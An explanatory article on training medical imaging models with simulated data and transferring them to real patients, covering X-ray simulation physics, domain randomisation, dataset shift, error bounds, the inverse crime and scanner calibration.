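# Sim-to-real transfer in medical machine learning: when models trained on simulated data work on real patients

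## What it means to train a medical model on simulated data

Medical machine learning uses programs that learn a skill, such as outlining an organ on a scan, from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The examples usually come from patients, but often there are too few of them, or they lack the correct answers that training requires. Developers then turn to simulated data, which much of the literature calls "synthetic data". These are training examples made by a computer instead of measured from a patient. Sim-to-real transfer is the next step, when a model trained on simulated examples has to work on real ones.

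In many hip operations, the surgeon sees the bones only through flat images from a C-arm, a mobile X-ray machine whose C-shaped frame swings around the patient. A program that could find the pelvis in these images could align each one with the three-dimensional CT scan taken before the operation, showing where the bones and instruments are in space. *The Impact of Machine Learning on 2D/3D Registration for Image-Guided Interventions* (Unberath, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes such guidance for an operation in which the surgeon cuts the hip socket free and turns it to a better position. The established software needs a person to mark the X-rays by hand before the alignment can start, which makes it much less useful.

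A neural network could take over the marking. It is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, which are set by supervised training. The developer collects X-rays and pairs each one with a label, the correct answer, which here gives the outlines of the bones and the positions of certain landmarks. The network produces an answer for each X-ray, a formula measures how much it differs from the label, and the computer adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the difference. After many thousands of rounds, the network can also mark new X-rays, provided they resemble the ones used in training. Developers check this on test data, which are labelled examples kept out of training, because a network can score well on its training examples by memorising them.

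Gao, Killeen and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic data accelerates the development of generalizable learning-based algorithms*, trained a network to find pelvic anatomy in X-rays without using any real X-rays. They took CT scans of 20 dead people from a research database, marked 14 landmarks in them by hand and used software to outline six bony structures. They then ran a simulator, a program that turns chosen causes (anatomy, disease, device settings) into the data that a device or patient would produce. The simulator computed what a C-arm would record from randomly chosen positions, producing 500 images for each scan and 10,000 in all. It projected the labels onto the simulated detector with the same geometry as the bones, so every image was already labeled. Making the images took about two hours and training took about five.

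The test data were 366 real X-rays of six cadavers. Researchers call this design Sim2Real because the model is trained on simulated data and tested on real data. They usually compare it with Real2Real, where both training and test data are real. To get the Real2Real result, Gao and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the X-rays of five cadavers and tested it on the sixth, repeating this until each cadaver had been used for testing.

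To compare outlines they used the Dice score, which measures the overlap between a predicted area A and a reference area B:

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The Dice score runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (perfect overlap). Two outlined regions of 100 pixels each that share 80 pixels score 0.80, and one "Dice point" is 0.01. The network trained on simulated X-rays scored 0.86, and the one trained on real X-rays scored 0.79. Their average landmark errors were 5.95 mm and 6.46 mm respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.14). The simulated set was far larger and covered 20 bodies instead of five, so the seven-point difference in Dice score reflects the quantity and variety of the data and does not mean that a simulated X-ray is better than a real one. The real X-rays came from cadavers, which have real bones but do not breathe or bleed, and no living patients took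 part.

Many medical models classify patients instead of drawing outlines. Their usual score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

### Why developers simulate

The most common reason to train on simulated data is the difficulty of getting labels. Unberath, Zaech and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *DeepDRR* that hospitals archive only a few of the X-rays from an operation, mainly those that document the outcome. Somebody would still have to label them. A network that learns alignment needs the position of the C-arm as its label, but this is almost never saved with the image, according to *Rapid patient-specific neural networks for intraoperative X-ray to volume registration*. In a simulation, the position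 is one of the settings, so it is already known.

Simulated labels also match their images exactly by construction. Gopinath, Hoopes and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic data in generalizable, learning-based neuroimaging*, observe that small mismatches between a hand-drawn outline and the underlying brain scan often disturb training, and that these mismatches disappear when the image is generated from the outline. However, any mistake in the original anatomy passes into every image the simulator makes from it.

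Some labels are impossible for even an expert to provide. A doctor comparing two brain scans may want to know how far each point of tissue has shifted between them, but nobody knows the true shifts in a real pair of scans. If a computer makes both images by bending one anatomy in two known ways, the shift at each point is known. Gopinath and colleagues train networks to align brain scans using such pairs. Similarly, the volume of diseased lung cannot be measured directly from a flat chest X-ray, but it can be measured from a CT scan.

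Simulation can also provide training images of devices that hospitals do not yet use. Gao and colleagues worked with a continuum manipulator, a flexible, snake-like surgical robot. It was still in preclinical testing, so routine care had produced no images of it. They placed its computer design file inside simulated X-rays, trained a network to find the robot, and tested the network on 264 real X-rays from cadaver experiments. The network's Dice score was 0.92, compared with 0.41 for a network trained on the few real images available.

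Privacy and rarity limit real data even for ordinary tasks. In *Synthetic Data in Healthcare*, McDuff, Curran and Kadambi (2023) describe how European and American privacy law, the cost of collection and a lack of incentives keep hospitals from sharing records, and how some patients are hard to recruit in sufficient numbers. Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, perform worse on darker skin, and a simulator can produce as many dark-skinned subjects as a developer needs. Data can be scarce even when no rare disease is involved. In *Adversarial robustness improvement for X-ray bone segmentation using synthetic data*, Fok, Fieselmann and colleagues (2024) wanted software that checks whether a patient is lying correctly for an X-ray. Archives hold mostly well-positioned images, so they computed images of other positions from CT scans.

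Both arguments have limits. A program trained on real records to generate new ones still depends on patients' data, and McDuff and colleagues leave it to regulators and review boards to decide whether its output counts as protected health information. They also warn that if all the rare cases are simulated and all the common ones are real, a model may learn to tell simulated data from real data instead of recognizing the disease.

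There is less reason to simulate data when real data are plentiful. Gao and colleagues also tested outlining COVID-19 damage in 2,951 chest X-rays, the only one of their three tasks that used images from patients instead of cadavers. Training on simulated X-rays gave 85% accuracy, compared with 94% for training on real ones. The labels may explain part of the gap, because software outlined the damage in the CT scans, while people working with a machine made the reference outlines on the real X-rays.

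### Three ways of making the data

A physics-based simulator takes in a three-dimensional description of a body, often a CT scan, together with the settings of a device. It puts out the image that the device would record, plus any label that the developer has attached to the body. At its centre is a forward model, the equation that maps causes to measurements. For an X-ray the simplest version follows a single ray:

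I = I₀ × exp(−∫ μ(x) dx)

Here I₀ is the intensity that leaves the X-ray tube, μ(x) is how strongly the tissue at point x weakens the ray, the integral adds this up along the ray's path, and I is the intensity that reaches the detector. DeepDRR, the simulator that Gao and colleagues used, adds effects the equation omits, including scattered radiation and detector noise, and takes about two seconds per image. Simulating individual photons as they pass through the body is even more realistic, but took about four hours for one X-ray on comparable hardware.

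Random synthesis from label maps dispenses with nearly all of the physics. A label map is an image in which each point carries the name of the tissue there instead of a brightness. Gopinath and colleagues, who work on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the brain, start from a set of such maps and repeat the following steps during training:

1. Pick a label map and bend it at random, so that the anatomy varies.
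2. Draw a random average brightness and a random spread for each tissue, and fill in every point of that tissue from this distribution.
3. Add blur, noise, uneven illumination and other faults of real scanners, each at random strength.
4. In some uses, resample the image to a coarser resolution.

The method produces an image and the warped label map, which serves as the image's label. Many of the images don't look like any real hospital scan. The method suits MRI because MRI brightness has no fixed scale. The same tissue may be bright on one scan and dark on the next, depending on the machine and its settings, whereas in CT a given number corresponds to a given density.

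A learned generator is a neural network that trains on real images and then makes new ones. It produces each new image from random noise, often with an instruction such as a label map or a sentence. *Synthetic Data in Radiological Imaging* (Sizikova, Badal and colleagues, 2024), a survey by scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, explains the main designs. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces images while another tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves against the other. A diffusion model trains on images to which the developer has added noise step by step, and it makes a new image by starting from pure noise and gradually removing it.

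A learned generator can reproduce textures that nobody knows how to write down as equations, but it is weaker on labels. An image generated from noise alone has no label, and an image generated from a label map is correctly labeled only to the extent that it matches the map. Gopinath and colleagues also argue that a generator can't produce images far beyond the range of its training data.

In practice, developers combine these methods. Rapuri, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *2D Versus 3D Diffusion for In Silico Training*, used a diffusion model to generate whole CT scans, then computed X-rays from them with a physics simulation. They generated the scans because a simulator that starts from real CT scans is limited to the bodies that people have scanned and labelled.

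### The sim-to-real gap and its remedies

The data on which a model trains form its source domain, and the data on which people use it form its target domain. When the source is simulated and the target real, performance usually falls, since no simulator reproduces a patient and a machine completely. This loss is the sim-to-real gap. Developers have three main remedies:

- More realistic simulation brings the simulated data closer to real data by modelling more of the anatomy and the physics.
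- Domain randomisation varies the simulator's settings widely, often beyond what is realistic, so that the model learns what stays constant.
- Domain adaptation uses some real data, often unlabelled, to bring simulated and real data, or the model's internal features of them, closer together.

With the first two, a developer can hope for zero-shot use, meaning use on a new kind of data without training on it. A developer who has a small set of labelled real examples can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on those examples.

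### Origins in robotics

Domain randomisation came from robotics, where practice on a physical machine is slow and sometimes dangerous. According to *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017), the idea dates back to at least 1997, when Jakobi proposed heavily randomising every aspect of a simulator that had no basis in reality and slightly randomising every aspect that did. *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Alghonaim and Johns, 2020) cites a drone that flew indoors without collisions after training only in simulation as an early success with neural networks.

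*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) made domain randomization widely known. The researchers trained a network on crude computer graphics to locate a simple object, such as a cone or a cube, on a table from a single camera picture. They randomly changed the colours, patterns, lights, camera position and clutter between pictures. With enough variety, they reasoned, "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation". The network's average error was about 1.5 cm on 480 real photographs, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated pictures. This was still accurate enough for a robot arm to grasp objects in a cluttered scene.

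Randomisation has not always been enough, even in robotics. *What Transfers in Robot Learning* (2026) reports a 2018 study of four-legged robots in which varying the simulated physics did not make walking transfer to the real robot. The engineers first had to improve their model of the motors, and then randomised only what was still uncertain.

Medical imaging took up simulated training data at about the same time, but at first emphasized realism. In *Single-image Tomography* (2017), a network learned to reconstruct the three-dimensional shape of a skull from one X-ray. It was trained on simulated X-rays because collecting as many real ones was impractical. Untrained viewers shown a real and a simulated X-ray picked the real one 50.21% of the time, no better than chance. This suggests that the simulated images looked realistic, but it is only indirect evidence that the network works on real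 X-rays, very few of which were available for testing.

DeepDRR followed in 2018. Its developers trained one network on conventional simulated X-rays and an identical one on their more realistic simulations, then tested both on real X-rays of cadavers. Only the second network found the landmarks of the pelvis, although the paper shows only sample pictures of this and gives no error figures. Image translation arrived in the same period. CycleGAN, a GAN from 2017, converts images from one style to another without matched pairs. Sizikova and colleagues list several medical uses of GANs, including Mahmood's method for making real and simulated endoscopy images more alike.

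*A Learning Strategy for Contrast-agnostic MRI Segmentation* (2020) brought domain randomisation to brain MRI. It introduced SynthSeg, a network that learned to outline brain regions from label maps alone. FreeSurfer, a widely used package for analysing brain scans, now includes SynthSeg.

Simulated training data have since become the norm in some specialties. *A thorough review on Deep Learning approaches to 2D-to-3D Registration* (Borghesi, van Beurden and colleagues, 2026) covers 41 studies on aligning flat images with three-dimensional scans, the general form of the hip surgeon's problem. Thirty trained on simulated data alone and only two on real data alone. Eleven also tested only on simulated data, so their results don't show how the networks would perform on a patient.

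## Why a model that works on simulated data can fail on patients

Suppose a program sorts the points of a scan into two tissues by brightness alone. In the simulated scans, tissue A has an average brightness of 100 and tissue B of 140, the two are equally common, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Training finds the best threshold, 120. Each tissue's average lies two standard deviations from the threshold, so noise pushes 2.3% of points across it and the program misclassifies them.

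The hospital's scanner adds 15 to every brightness. Tissue A now averages 115, only half a standard deviation below the threshold, and the program mistakes 30.9% of it for B. It almost never misreads tissue B, which now averages 155. The average error is about 15.4%, nearly seven times the error on simulated scans. More simulated scans of the same kind would not help, because 120 is already the best threshold for them.

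### How simulators go wrong

A simulator can get the appearance of its images wrong, with a brightness offset or the wrong noise, contrast or artefacts. It can also sample from the wrong patient population, assign the wrong labels, or leave out a physical effect. A single simulator often makes several of these errors.

Hsu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic-to-Real Transfer in Cerebral Microbleed Generation and Segmentation*, trained a network to find microbleeds, which are tiny old bleeds in the brain that appear as dark spots on certain MRI scans. To make the training data, they took scans without microbleeds from 75 patients and drew five dark ellipsoids into each. They tested the network on real scans of 52 other patients, half of whom had microbleeds. Its sensitivity, the share of real bleeds it found, was about 87% as high as that of a network trained on 78 real scans with bleeds.

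The researchers set the size, shape and darkness of the simulated bleeds from measurements of real ones, but the two still looked different. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the median contrast with the surrounding tissue was 112 for simulated bleeds and 126 for real ones. Every simulated scan also had exactly five bleeds, whereas 42 of the 78 real training scans had fewer than five and 18 had ten or more.

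The labels also came from different sources. The simulator counted a point as part of a bleed if a blending formula gave it a value above 0.5, while a neurologist outlined the real bleeds by eye. Castro, Walker and Glocker point out in *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) that a model trained on hand-drawn outlines learns to copy that way of drawing, which may not match the true anatomy. Similarly, a model trained on simulated labels learns the simulator's rule.

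Simulated disease can also be too clear-cut. In *Synthetic Generation and Latent Projection Denoising of Rim Lesions in Multiple Sclerosis* (2025), a radiologist looked at 55 real rim lesions (multiple sclerosis lesions with a distinctive border) and 55 made by a learned generator. The radiologist accepted 40% of the generated lesions as true rim lesions, but only 29% of the real ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the generator having captured the less ambiguous features of a rim. The radiologist saw only one slice of each lesion, which partly explains why both figures are low.

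Finally, Hsu and colleagues darkened the image without simulating the magnetic disturbance that makes a real bleed dark. Because the other differences were also present, their study can't show how much of the shortfall came from this omission. The result also depended strongly on the network design.

Gröhl, Else and colleagues (2023), in *Moving beyond simulation*, came closer to isolating the effect of an incomplete forward model. They worked on photoacoustic imaging, in which tissue absorbs a laser pulse, warms slightly and gives off a sound wave that detectors record. The goal is to estimate how strongly each point absorbs light, which can reveal the oxygen level of blood. They made phantoms from an oil-based material, measured the optical properties of each, and simulated a "digital twin" of every phantom and of the imaging device. They then trained one network on simulated images of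 84 phantoms and another on real images of the same phantoms.

On real images of 18 other phantoms, the network trained on simulations had a median error of 37% for the objects embedded in them, compared with 29% for the other network. The simulated and measured signals had matched well overall, with a correlation of 0.94, but the network trained on simulations still predicted strong absorption in the water around the phantom. The simulation had no measurement noise and modelled the sound waves in two dimensions instead of three. Both error figures are rough because the measured optical properties used as the correct answers were uncertain by about 20%.

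Magnetic resonance spectroscopy (MRS), which estimates the concentrations of chemicals in tissue from a scanner's signal, has similar problems. *The Sim-to-Real Gap in MRS Quantification* (2026) says that MRS simulations need more realistic peak shapes, distortions and noise. *Synthetic Data in MR Spectroscopy* lists unrealistic nuisance signals among the remaining gaps.

### Covariate, prior and concept shift

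Statisticians describe a mismatch between training and use as a shift in probabilities. Let X be the image and Y its correct label. P(X) describes how common each kind of image is, P(Y) how common each label is, and P(Y | X) how likely each label is for a given image. *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (Hoffmann, 2025) distinguishes three basic kinds of shift.

In **covariate shift**, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, T1-weighted and T2-weighted MRI scans show the same brain with very different brightness, but the correct outline of each structure is the same on both. Most errors in the appearance of simulated data cause covariate shift, as does anatomy that the simulator never drew, provided that doctors would label it by the same rules.

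In **prior shift**, the frequency of each class, P(Y), changes but the appearance of each class, P(X | Y), does not. Suppose half of the simulated scans show a disease, and a model detects 90% of the diseased cases and clears 90% of the healthy ones. Then 90% of its alarms are correct. In a hospital where 5% of patients have the disease, only about 32% of its alarms are correct, although diseased and healthy scans look exactly as they did in training. More realistic images would not fix this. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that methods which correct for differences between scanners fail when the frequency of disease has changed.

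In **concept shift**, P(Y | X) changes, so the correct answer for the same image is different. Hoffmann describes a model that learns to estimate age from brain scans and associates enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, with old age. Children with Canavan disease, a rare brain disorder, often have enlarged ventricles too, so the model would predict that they are old. Labels that follow a different rule from the doctor's also cause concept shift. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls concept shift the most severe of the shifts and lists changes in diagnostic criteria and clinical guidelines among its causes.

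An effect missing from the forward model can cause either covariate or concept shift. Omitted noise mostly changes what the images look like. Other omissions change what a measurement means. In photoacoustic imaging the initial pressure at a point is

pressure = Γ × absorption × light intensity

where Γ, the Grüneisen parameter, describes how strongly a material turns absorbed energy into pressure. Gröhl and colleagues left variation in Γ out of their simulations. If a patient's tissue has twice the assumed Γ, half the absorption produces the same pressure, so the learned answer for that signal is wrong by a factor of two.

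How a shift is classified also depends on the model's input. A change of scanner normally counts as covariate shift, because someone looking at the whole scan can still tell that the darker tissue is A. But the program in the opening example receives only one brightness value at a time. A value of 125 probably means tissue B in the simulation and tissue A in the hospital, so for this program the same offset is a concept shift.

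Developers therefore need to identify the shift before they choose a remedy. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the same advice for robots, where engineers can run identical commands in the simulator and on the robot and compare the responses. Such a direct comparison is rarely possible with patients, which is one reason Gröhl and colleagues built phantoms.

### A bound on the error in patients

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a model can do when it moves from one kind of data to another. For models that choose between two classes, it reads:

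target error ≤ source error + ½ × d + λ

- The source error is how often the model is wrong on new simulated data.
- The distance d measures how differently the two domains can affect models of the same type. Take any two such models, and find how often they disagree on simulated images and how often on real ones. The distance is twice the largest gap between these two rates that any pair can produce.
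- λ is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single model of this type can reach.

The proof compares the trained model with the best joint model, the one that achieves λ. On real data, the trained model's error is at most the joint model's error plus the rate at which the two models disagree. That rate is at most ½ × d higher than their disagreement rate on simulated data, which is at most the sum of their errors on that data. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

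The threshold program, for example, has a source error of 2.3%. The largest gap in disagreement between simulated and real points comes from comparing a threshold of 107.5 with one so low that it calls everything B. These two disagree on every point darker than 107.5, which is 38.7% of the simulated points but only 11.3% of the real ones, so ½ × d is 27.4%. The best single threshold for both scanners is 127.5, which misreads 5.4% of points on each, making λ 10.9%. The bound is therefore about 41%, while the actual error is 15.4%. Because the bound is often loose, it is mainly useful for showing which quantities matter.

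Developers can lower the source error with more simulated data and longer training, which cost little. More realistic simulation and domain adaptation both lower d, the distance between the simulated and real domains. Neither has to remove every visible difference, because d counts only differences that could change how often two models of the given type disagree. Ben-David and colleagues chose this distance because stricter measures inflate the bound. They showed that developers can estimate this kind of distance without labels by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart. The more easily the classifier succeeds, the greater the distance.

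Domain randomisation fits the formula less neatly. A source domain of widely varied images may be no closer to the narrow range of images from one hospital than a less varied one. Randomisation helps because a model that does well on all the variations can't depend much on any of them. The term d doesn't capture this benefit because it takes into account every model of the type, including those that depend heavily on the variations.

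Better, more varied or translated images don't help when the labels disagree, because they change X but keep the simulator's Y. If a simulator's scans are indistinguishable from real ones but its rule labels 10% of the points differently from a radiologist, the distance between simulated and real scans is zero. Any model is still wrong by one standard or the other on every disputed point, so its source and target errors add up to at least 10%, and λ is therefore at least 10%. A model that learned the simulator's rule perfectly would have no source error but would be wrong on 10% of the points in the hospital.

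Unlabelled real scans are little help here either. Castro and colleagues argue that when people make the labels by looking at the image, as with hand-drawn outlines, the images alone contain no information about the labelling rule. Developers have to change the simulator's labelling rule, relabel the data, or add real examples with the right labels. Ben-David and colleagues showed that if training gives weight α to errors on labelled real data and 1 − α to errors on simulated data, the penalty for the mismatch shrinks to (1 − α) × (½ × d + λ). Labelled real data are thus the one remedy that reduces the effect of both d and λ, although a small set adds error from chance.

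λ can also be high because the model is too simple. If the threshold program could compare each point with the average brightness of its scan, it would make 2.3% errors on both scanners, and λ would fall from 10.9% to 4.6%. Here the labels agree, so a better model can remove the problem.

### The inverse crime

Many medical programs solve an inverse problem, working back from measurements to their causes, such as from recorded sound waves to the tissue that produced them. Developers often test these programs on simulated measurements. If the forward model that simulates the test measurements is also part of the program, or produced its training data, the developers commit the "inverse crime". According to *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2004), the mathematicians Colton and Kress coined the term and warned that the test then becomes trivial.

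A simple version of Wirgin's algebra shows the problem. Suppose a device's reading is p + 0.2p², where p is the quantity a doctor wants to know, but the developer's program assumes that the reading equals p. If the test data are simulated with the developer's equation, the program recovers p exactly. On the real device, a true value of 0.5 produces a reading of 0.55, so the program's answer is 10% too high. Simulated tests cannot reveal this error, however many are run, because they use the same wrong equation.

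Testing a trained model on fresh data from the same simulator measures only the source error in Ben-David's bound. The training and test data come from the same distribution, so the distance between them is zero, and the simulator labels both by the same rule. The threshold program would have a 2.3% error rate on such a test regardless of which scanner the hospital used.

Kirchner and Frenz (2021), in *Quantitative photoacoustic oximetry imaging by multiple illumination learned spectral decoloring*, show that a model's accuracy on simulated data can be a poor guide to its accuracy on real measurements. They trained four models on 4,000 simulated volumes to estimate blood oxygen. On 1,000 further simulated volumes, all four had median errors below 3 percentage points. The researchers then scanned phantoms containing thin tubes of copper and nickel salts, which absorb light much as blood with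 more or less oxygen does. With light from four positions as input, the median error was 2.9 points for a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, and 5.3 for a neural network. When the researchers scanned along the tubes, a direction they had not simulated, the errors rose to 4.5 and 12.0 points. The standard formula, which needs no training, had an error of 7.2 points, so the neural network did worse than using no trained model.

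Testing a model on data simulated in a different way is a partial safeguard. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms* reviews electrical impedance tomography, which uses voltages at electrodes on the skin to map how well tissues conduct electricity. It recommends making the test data with an independent forward model, or at least dividing the body into a much finer grid than the reconstruction program uses. *AdjointFlow* (2026), a study of non-medical problems such as seismic imaging, includes a similar test. Its training data came from a highly accurate numerical method and some of its test data from cruder ones, which changed the measurements by up to 10%.

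Changing the method used to solve an equation doesn't add back anything the equation omits. Developers also tend to add independent random noise to each simulated measurement, but according to the impedance review, errors in patients are correlated because the patient moves, the body surface changes shape and the electrodes' contact with the skin varies. In MRI, Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2022) found in *Implicit data crimes* that training and testing on already processed files produces similarly over-optimistic results.

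Wirgin defends the inverse crime (testing a method on data simulated with the method's own equation) as a first check, since a method that fails this test has a serious flaw. In his example, a program locates a mirror from a wave that bounces off it. Even with a perfect equation, infinitely many positions fit a single reflection. The simulated test reveals this ambiguity and shows that a second wave of a different frequency resolves it.

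## Making the simulator more realistic

The most direct way to narrow the sim-to-real gap is to add the physics that a simulator leaves out. This approach suits X-ray imaging because physicists have measured and published how strongly common materials weaken X-rays at each energy. MRI needs a different forward model, described in the later section on reconstructing scans.

### From a CT scan to an X-ray

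The attenuation equation given earlier treats every photon alike. A real X-ray tube emits photons of many energies, measured in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and tissue stops low-energy photons far more readily than high-energy ones. DeepDRR, the simulator by Unberath and colleagues, accounts for this difference.

DeepDRR begins by splitting the CT scan into air, soft tissue and bone. A CT scan gives each point a value in Hounsfield units (HU), where air is −1000 and water is 0. Earlier simulators separated the materials by setting thresholds on this value, but soft tissue runs from about −150 to 300 HU and bone from 200 to 3000. A point at 250 HU could therefore be either, and the two weaken X-rays very differently. DeepDRR instead uses a neural network, trained on ten hand-labelled whole-body scans, that misclassified about 2% of points.

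The program then traces a straight line from the X-ray source to each detector pixel, measures how much of each material lies on the line, and applies the attenuation law at every energy:

I = Σ_E p(E) × E × exp(−Σ_m μ_m(E) × l_m)

Here p(E) is the number of photons of energy E sent towards the pixel, μ_m(E) is how strongly each centimetre of material m weakens a beam of photons of that energy, and l_m is the length of that material along the line, in centimetres. The formula multiplies by E because the detector records energy, so higher-energy photons count for more.

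A simplified beam has one million photons at 40 keV and one million at 80 keV. One ray crosses 20 cm of soft tissue, and a neighbouring ray crosses 18 cm of soft tissue and 2 cm of bone. With rounded attenuation values, the share of 40 keV photons that pass through the second path is exp(−(0.28 × 18 + 1.28 × 2)) = exp(−7.6), or about 0.05%.

| | Soft tissue, per cm | Bone, per cm | Photons arriving, no bone | Photons arriving, 2 cm of bone |
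|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 keV | 0.28 | 1.28 | 3,698 | 500 |
| 80 keV | 0.19 | 0.43 | 22,371 | 13,843 |
| Energy recorded | | | 1.94 million keV | 1.13 million keV |

The pixel behind the bone records 42% less energy than its neighbour, and this difference is the shadow that a doctor sees.

A naïve simulator uses one energy and one material, so it treats bone as soft tissue with about 1.8 times the density. At 60 keV, the average energy of this beam, the attenuation coefficient is 0.22 per cm for soft tissue and 0.40 per cm for the simulated bone. The shadow of 2 cm of bone is then 1 − exp(−2 × 0.18), or 30%, which is too faint. Gao, Killeen and colleagues (2022) also noticed in *SyntheX*, an earlier version of their hip study, that bones stand out much less in naïve simulations.

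Correcting only the material makes the shadow too strong, at 53% with bone's true 60 keV value of about 0.60. This happens because the body removes most of the weak photons early on, so mainly 80 keV photons reach the detector, and these pass through bone more easily. This effect is beam hardening, which a single-energy simulator cannot reproduce.

Some photons also change direction inside the body and land on the wrong pixel. This scatter spreads a smooth haze over the image. If it adds one million keV to each pixel in the example, the shadow shrinks from 42% to 28%. DeepDRR estimates scatter with a second neural network, trained on 330 images from a much slower simulation. On another 30 images, its mean squared error was 6.4% of the total scatter energy.

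The last step adds noise. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that receives N of them on average typically receives N plus or minus √N. The pixel behind the bone receives 14,343 photons on average, give or take 120, an error of less than 1%. At a hundredth of the dose it receives 143, give or take 12, an error of 8%. DeepDRR draws this noise at random, blurs it slightly because signal leaks between neighbouring pixels in a real detector, and adds electronic noise that runs along rows because the detector reads out one row at a time.

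The Monte Carlo method simulates individual photons, drawing at random whether each is absorbed, deflected or passes through. Scatter, beam hardening and photon noise then need no separate formulas, but the simulation is much slower. At four hours per image, a training set of 10,000 images would occupy one graphics card for more than four years. *Methodology to create 3D models of COVID-19 pathologies for virtual clinical trials* describes a compromise, a simulator that traces rays for the sharp part of the image and uses Monte Carlo only for the scatter, which has no fine detail and can be computed on coarse pixels 5 mm wide.

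How much physics a simulator needs also depends on the body part. *A virtual imaging study of microcalcification detection performance in digital breast tomosynthesis* simulated breast X-rays at a single energy of 23 keV. This was reasonable because the average energy of the beam leaving the breast was 23.0 keV for a 50 mm thick breast and only 23.5 keV for a 65 mm one. A single energy would not be reasonable for the pelvis, which contains thick bone. A later section gives the measured benefit of realism for hip X-rays.

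### Checking a simulator against reality

gVirtualXray is a free simulator that applies the same multi-energy law to surface models of organs, built from triangles like the objects in a video game. It ignores scatter. Pointon, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation of X-ray projections on GPU*, compared it with a Monte Carlo program on a digital model of a five-year-old boy. The Monte Carlo image took ten days and gVirtualXray's took 23 milliseconds. The average difference per pixel was 3.12%. Vidal, Afshari and colleagues (2025), in *X-ray simulations with gVXR in education, digital twining, experiment planning*, give a figure of 2.23% for the same model. They note that the agreement holds when scattering is ignored, so the test supports the attenuation calculation and leaves the haze unexamined.

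Pointon and colleagues also compared a simulated image with a real radiograph of Lungman, a life-size phantom of a man's chest made from materials that absorb X-rays much as tissue does. They scanned the phantom with CT, turned the scan into surface models and simulated the radiograph. The two images differed by 1.56% on average. This figure excludes alignment errors, because an optimisation program had positioned the simulated phantom to make the images match as closely as possible. The phantom also stayed still between the CT scan and the radiograph.

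In *Evaluation of attenuation-based simulated X-ray images for image-guided radiotherapy*, Jungreuthmayer, Arnold and colleagues (2026) tested software that uses a CT scan to predict the X-rays taken in the treatment room to check a patient's position. They compared its images with real X-rays of three phantoms and 57 patients. The table gives the average pixel error as a share of the brightness range.

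| Region | Phantom | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Chest | 4.1% | 10.7% |
| Head | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Pelvis | 2.6% | 4.0% |

The error grew least in the head, which is rigid. The chest patients were breathing freely, and some of their CT scans covered less of the body than the X-rays did. When the researchers looked only at the area being treated, the chest error fell to 6.0%. In the pelvis, organs had moved between the two scans. Much of the extra error therefore comes from comparing two different states of the same body, and is weak evidence about the accuracy of the simulated physics. Brainlab, which makes the software, helped fund the study and employs two of its authors.

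Training images don't have to match any particular patient, so pixel error is only an indirect guide to their usefulness. In *Development and Analysis of a Pipeline for Cardiac Ultrasound Simulation*, Bauer, Manini and colleagues (2024) instead trained a neural network to outline the heart's mitral valve on real ultrasound images, then tested it on simulated ones. Its Dice score was 0.72 on real images and 0.31 on simulated ones. Smoothing the simulated images with the kind of filter that real machines use raised the score to 0.37. Also cropping them to the area around the valve raised it to 0.46, so poorly simulated tissue elsewhere had been lowering the score. The simulated images also lacked the shadows that appear in some real ones.

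This test runs in the opposite direction from Sim2Real. It shows that the simulated images differed from the network's training data, but a network trained on simulated images might still work on real ones. The simulations were also based on only three patients' anatomy.

### Calibrating a simulator to one machine

Published tables describe materials, but the brightness and blur of an image also depend on the individual machine. To calibrate their simulator, Jungreuthmayer and colleagues took X-rays with nothing in the beam, which gave the starting intensity I₀ at each pixel. They also imaged blocks of tissue-like material of known size and density in both the CT scanner and the X-ray machine to find how much attenuation corresponds to a given number of Hounsfield units.

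The hospital had three X-ray machines of the same model. The starting intensities of two differed by about 3%, while the third, which had a slightly different layout, differed from both by about 23%. When the researchers simulated an X-ray of the chest phantom using the similar machine's starting intensity, the average error rose by a fifth. Using the third machine's intensity more than doubled the error. The researchers recommend calibrating each machine separately.

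A few measurements can be enough. In the breast study above, the researchers imaged one 50 mm block of plastic on the real machine and used it to set two factors, so that the simulated images matched the real ones in average brightness and signal-to-noise ratio. They took the blur from a separate measurement of the detector.

Quantitative ultrasound, which estimates tissue properties from the frequencies in the returning echoes, has a particularly clear method of calibration. Soylu and Oelze (2023), in *Calibrating Data Mismatches in Deep Learning-Based Quantitative Ultrasound Using Setting Transfer Functions*, start from the idea that the strength of the echo at each depth and frequency is a product:

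recorded signal = system response × tissue signal

If two machines, or two settings of one machine, scan the same phantom, the tissue signal is the same in both recordings, so dividing one recording by the other cancels that signal and leaves the ratio of the system responses, called the transfer function. Suppose a phantom returns a signal of 20 at 5 MHz on the training machine and 30 on the hospital machine. The transfer function at 5 MHz is 30/20, or 1.5. Multiplying a training example with a strength of 12 at that frequency by 1.5 gives 18, roughly what the hospital machine would have recorded from the same tissue. The developer can convert the whole training set this way before training the network.

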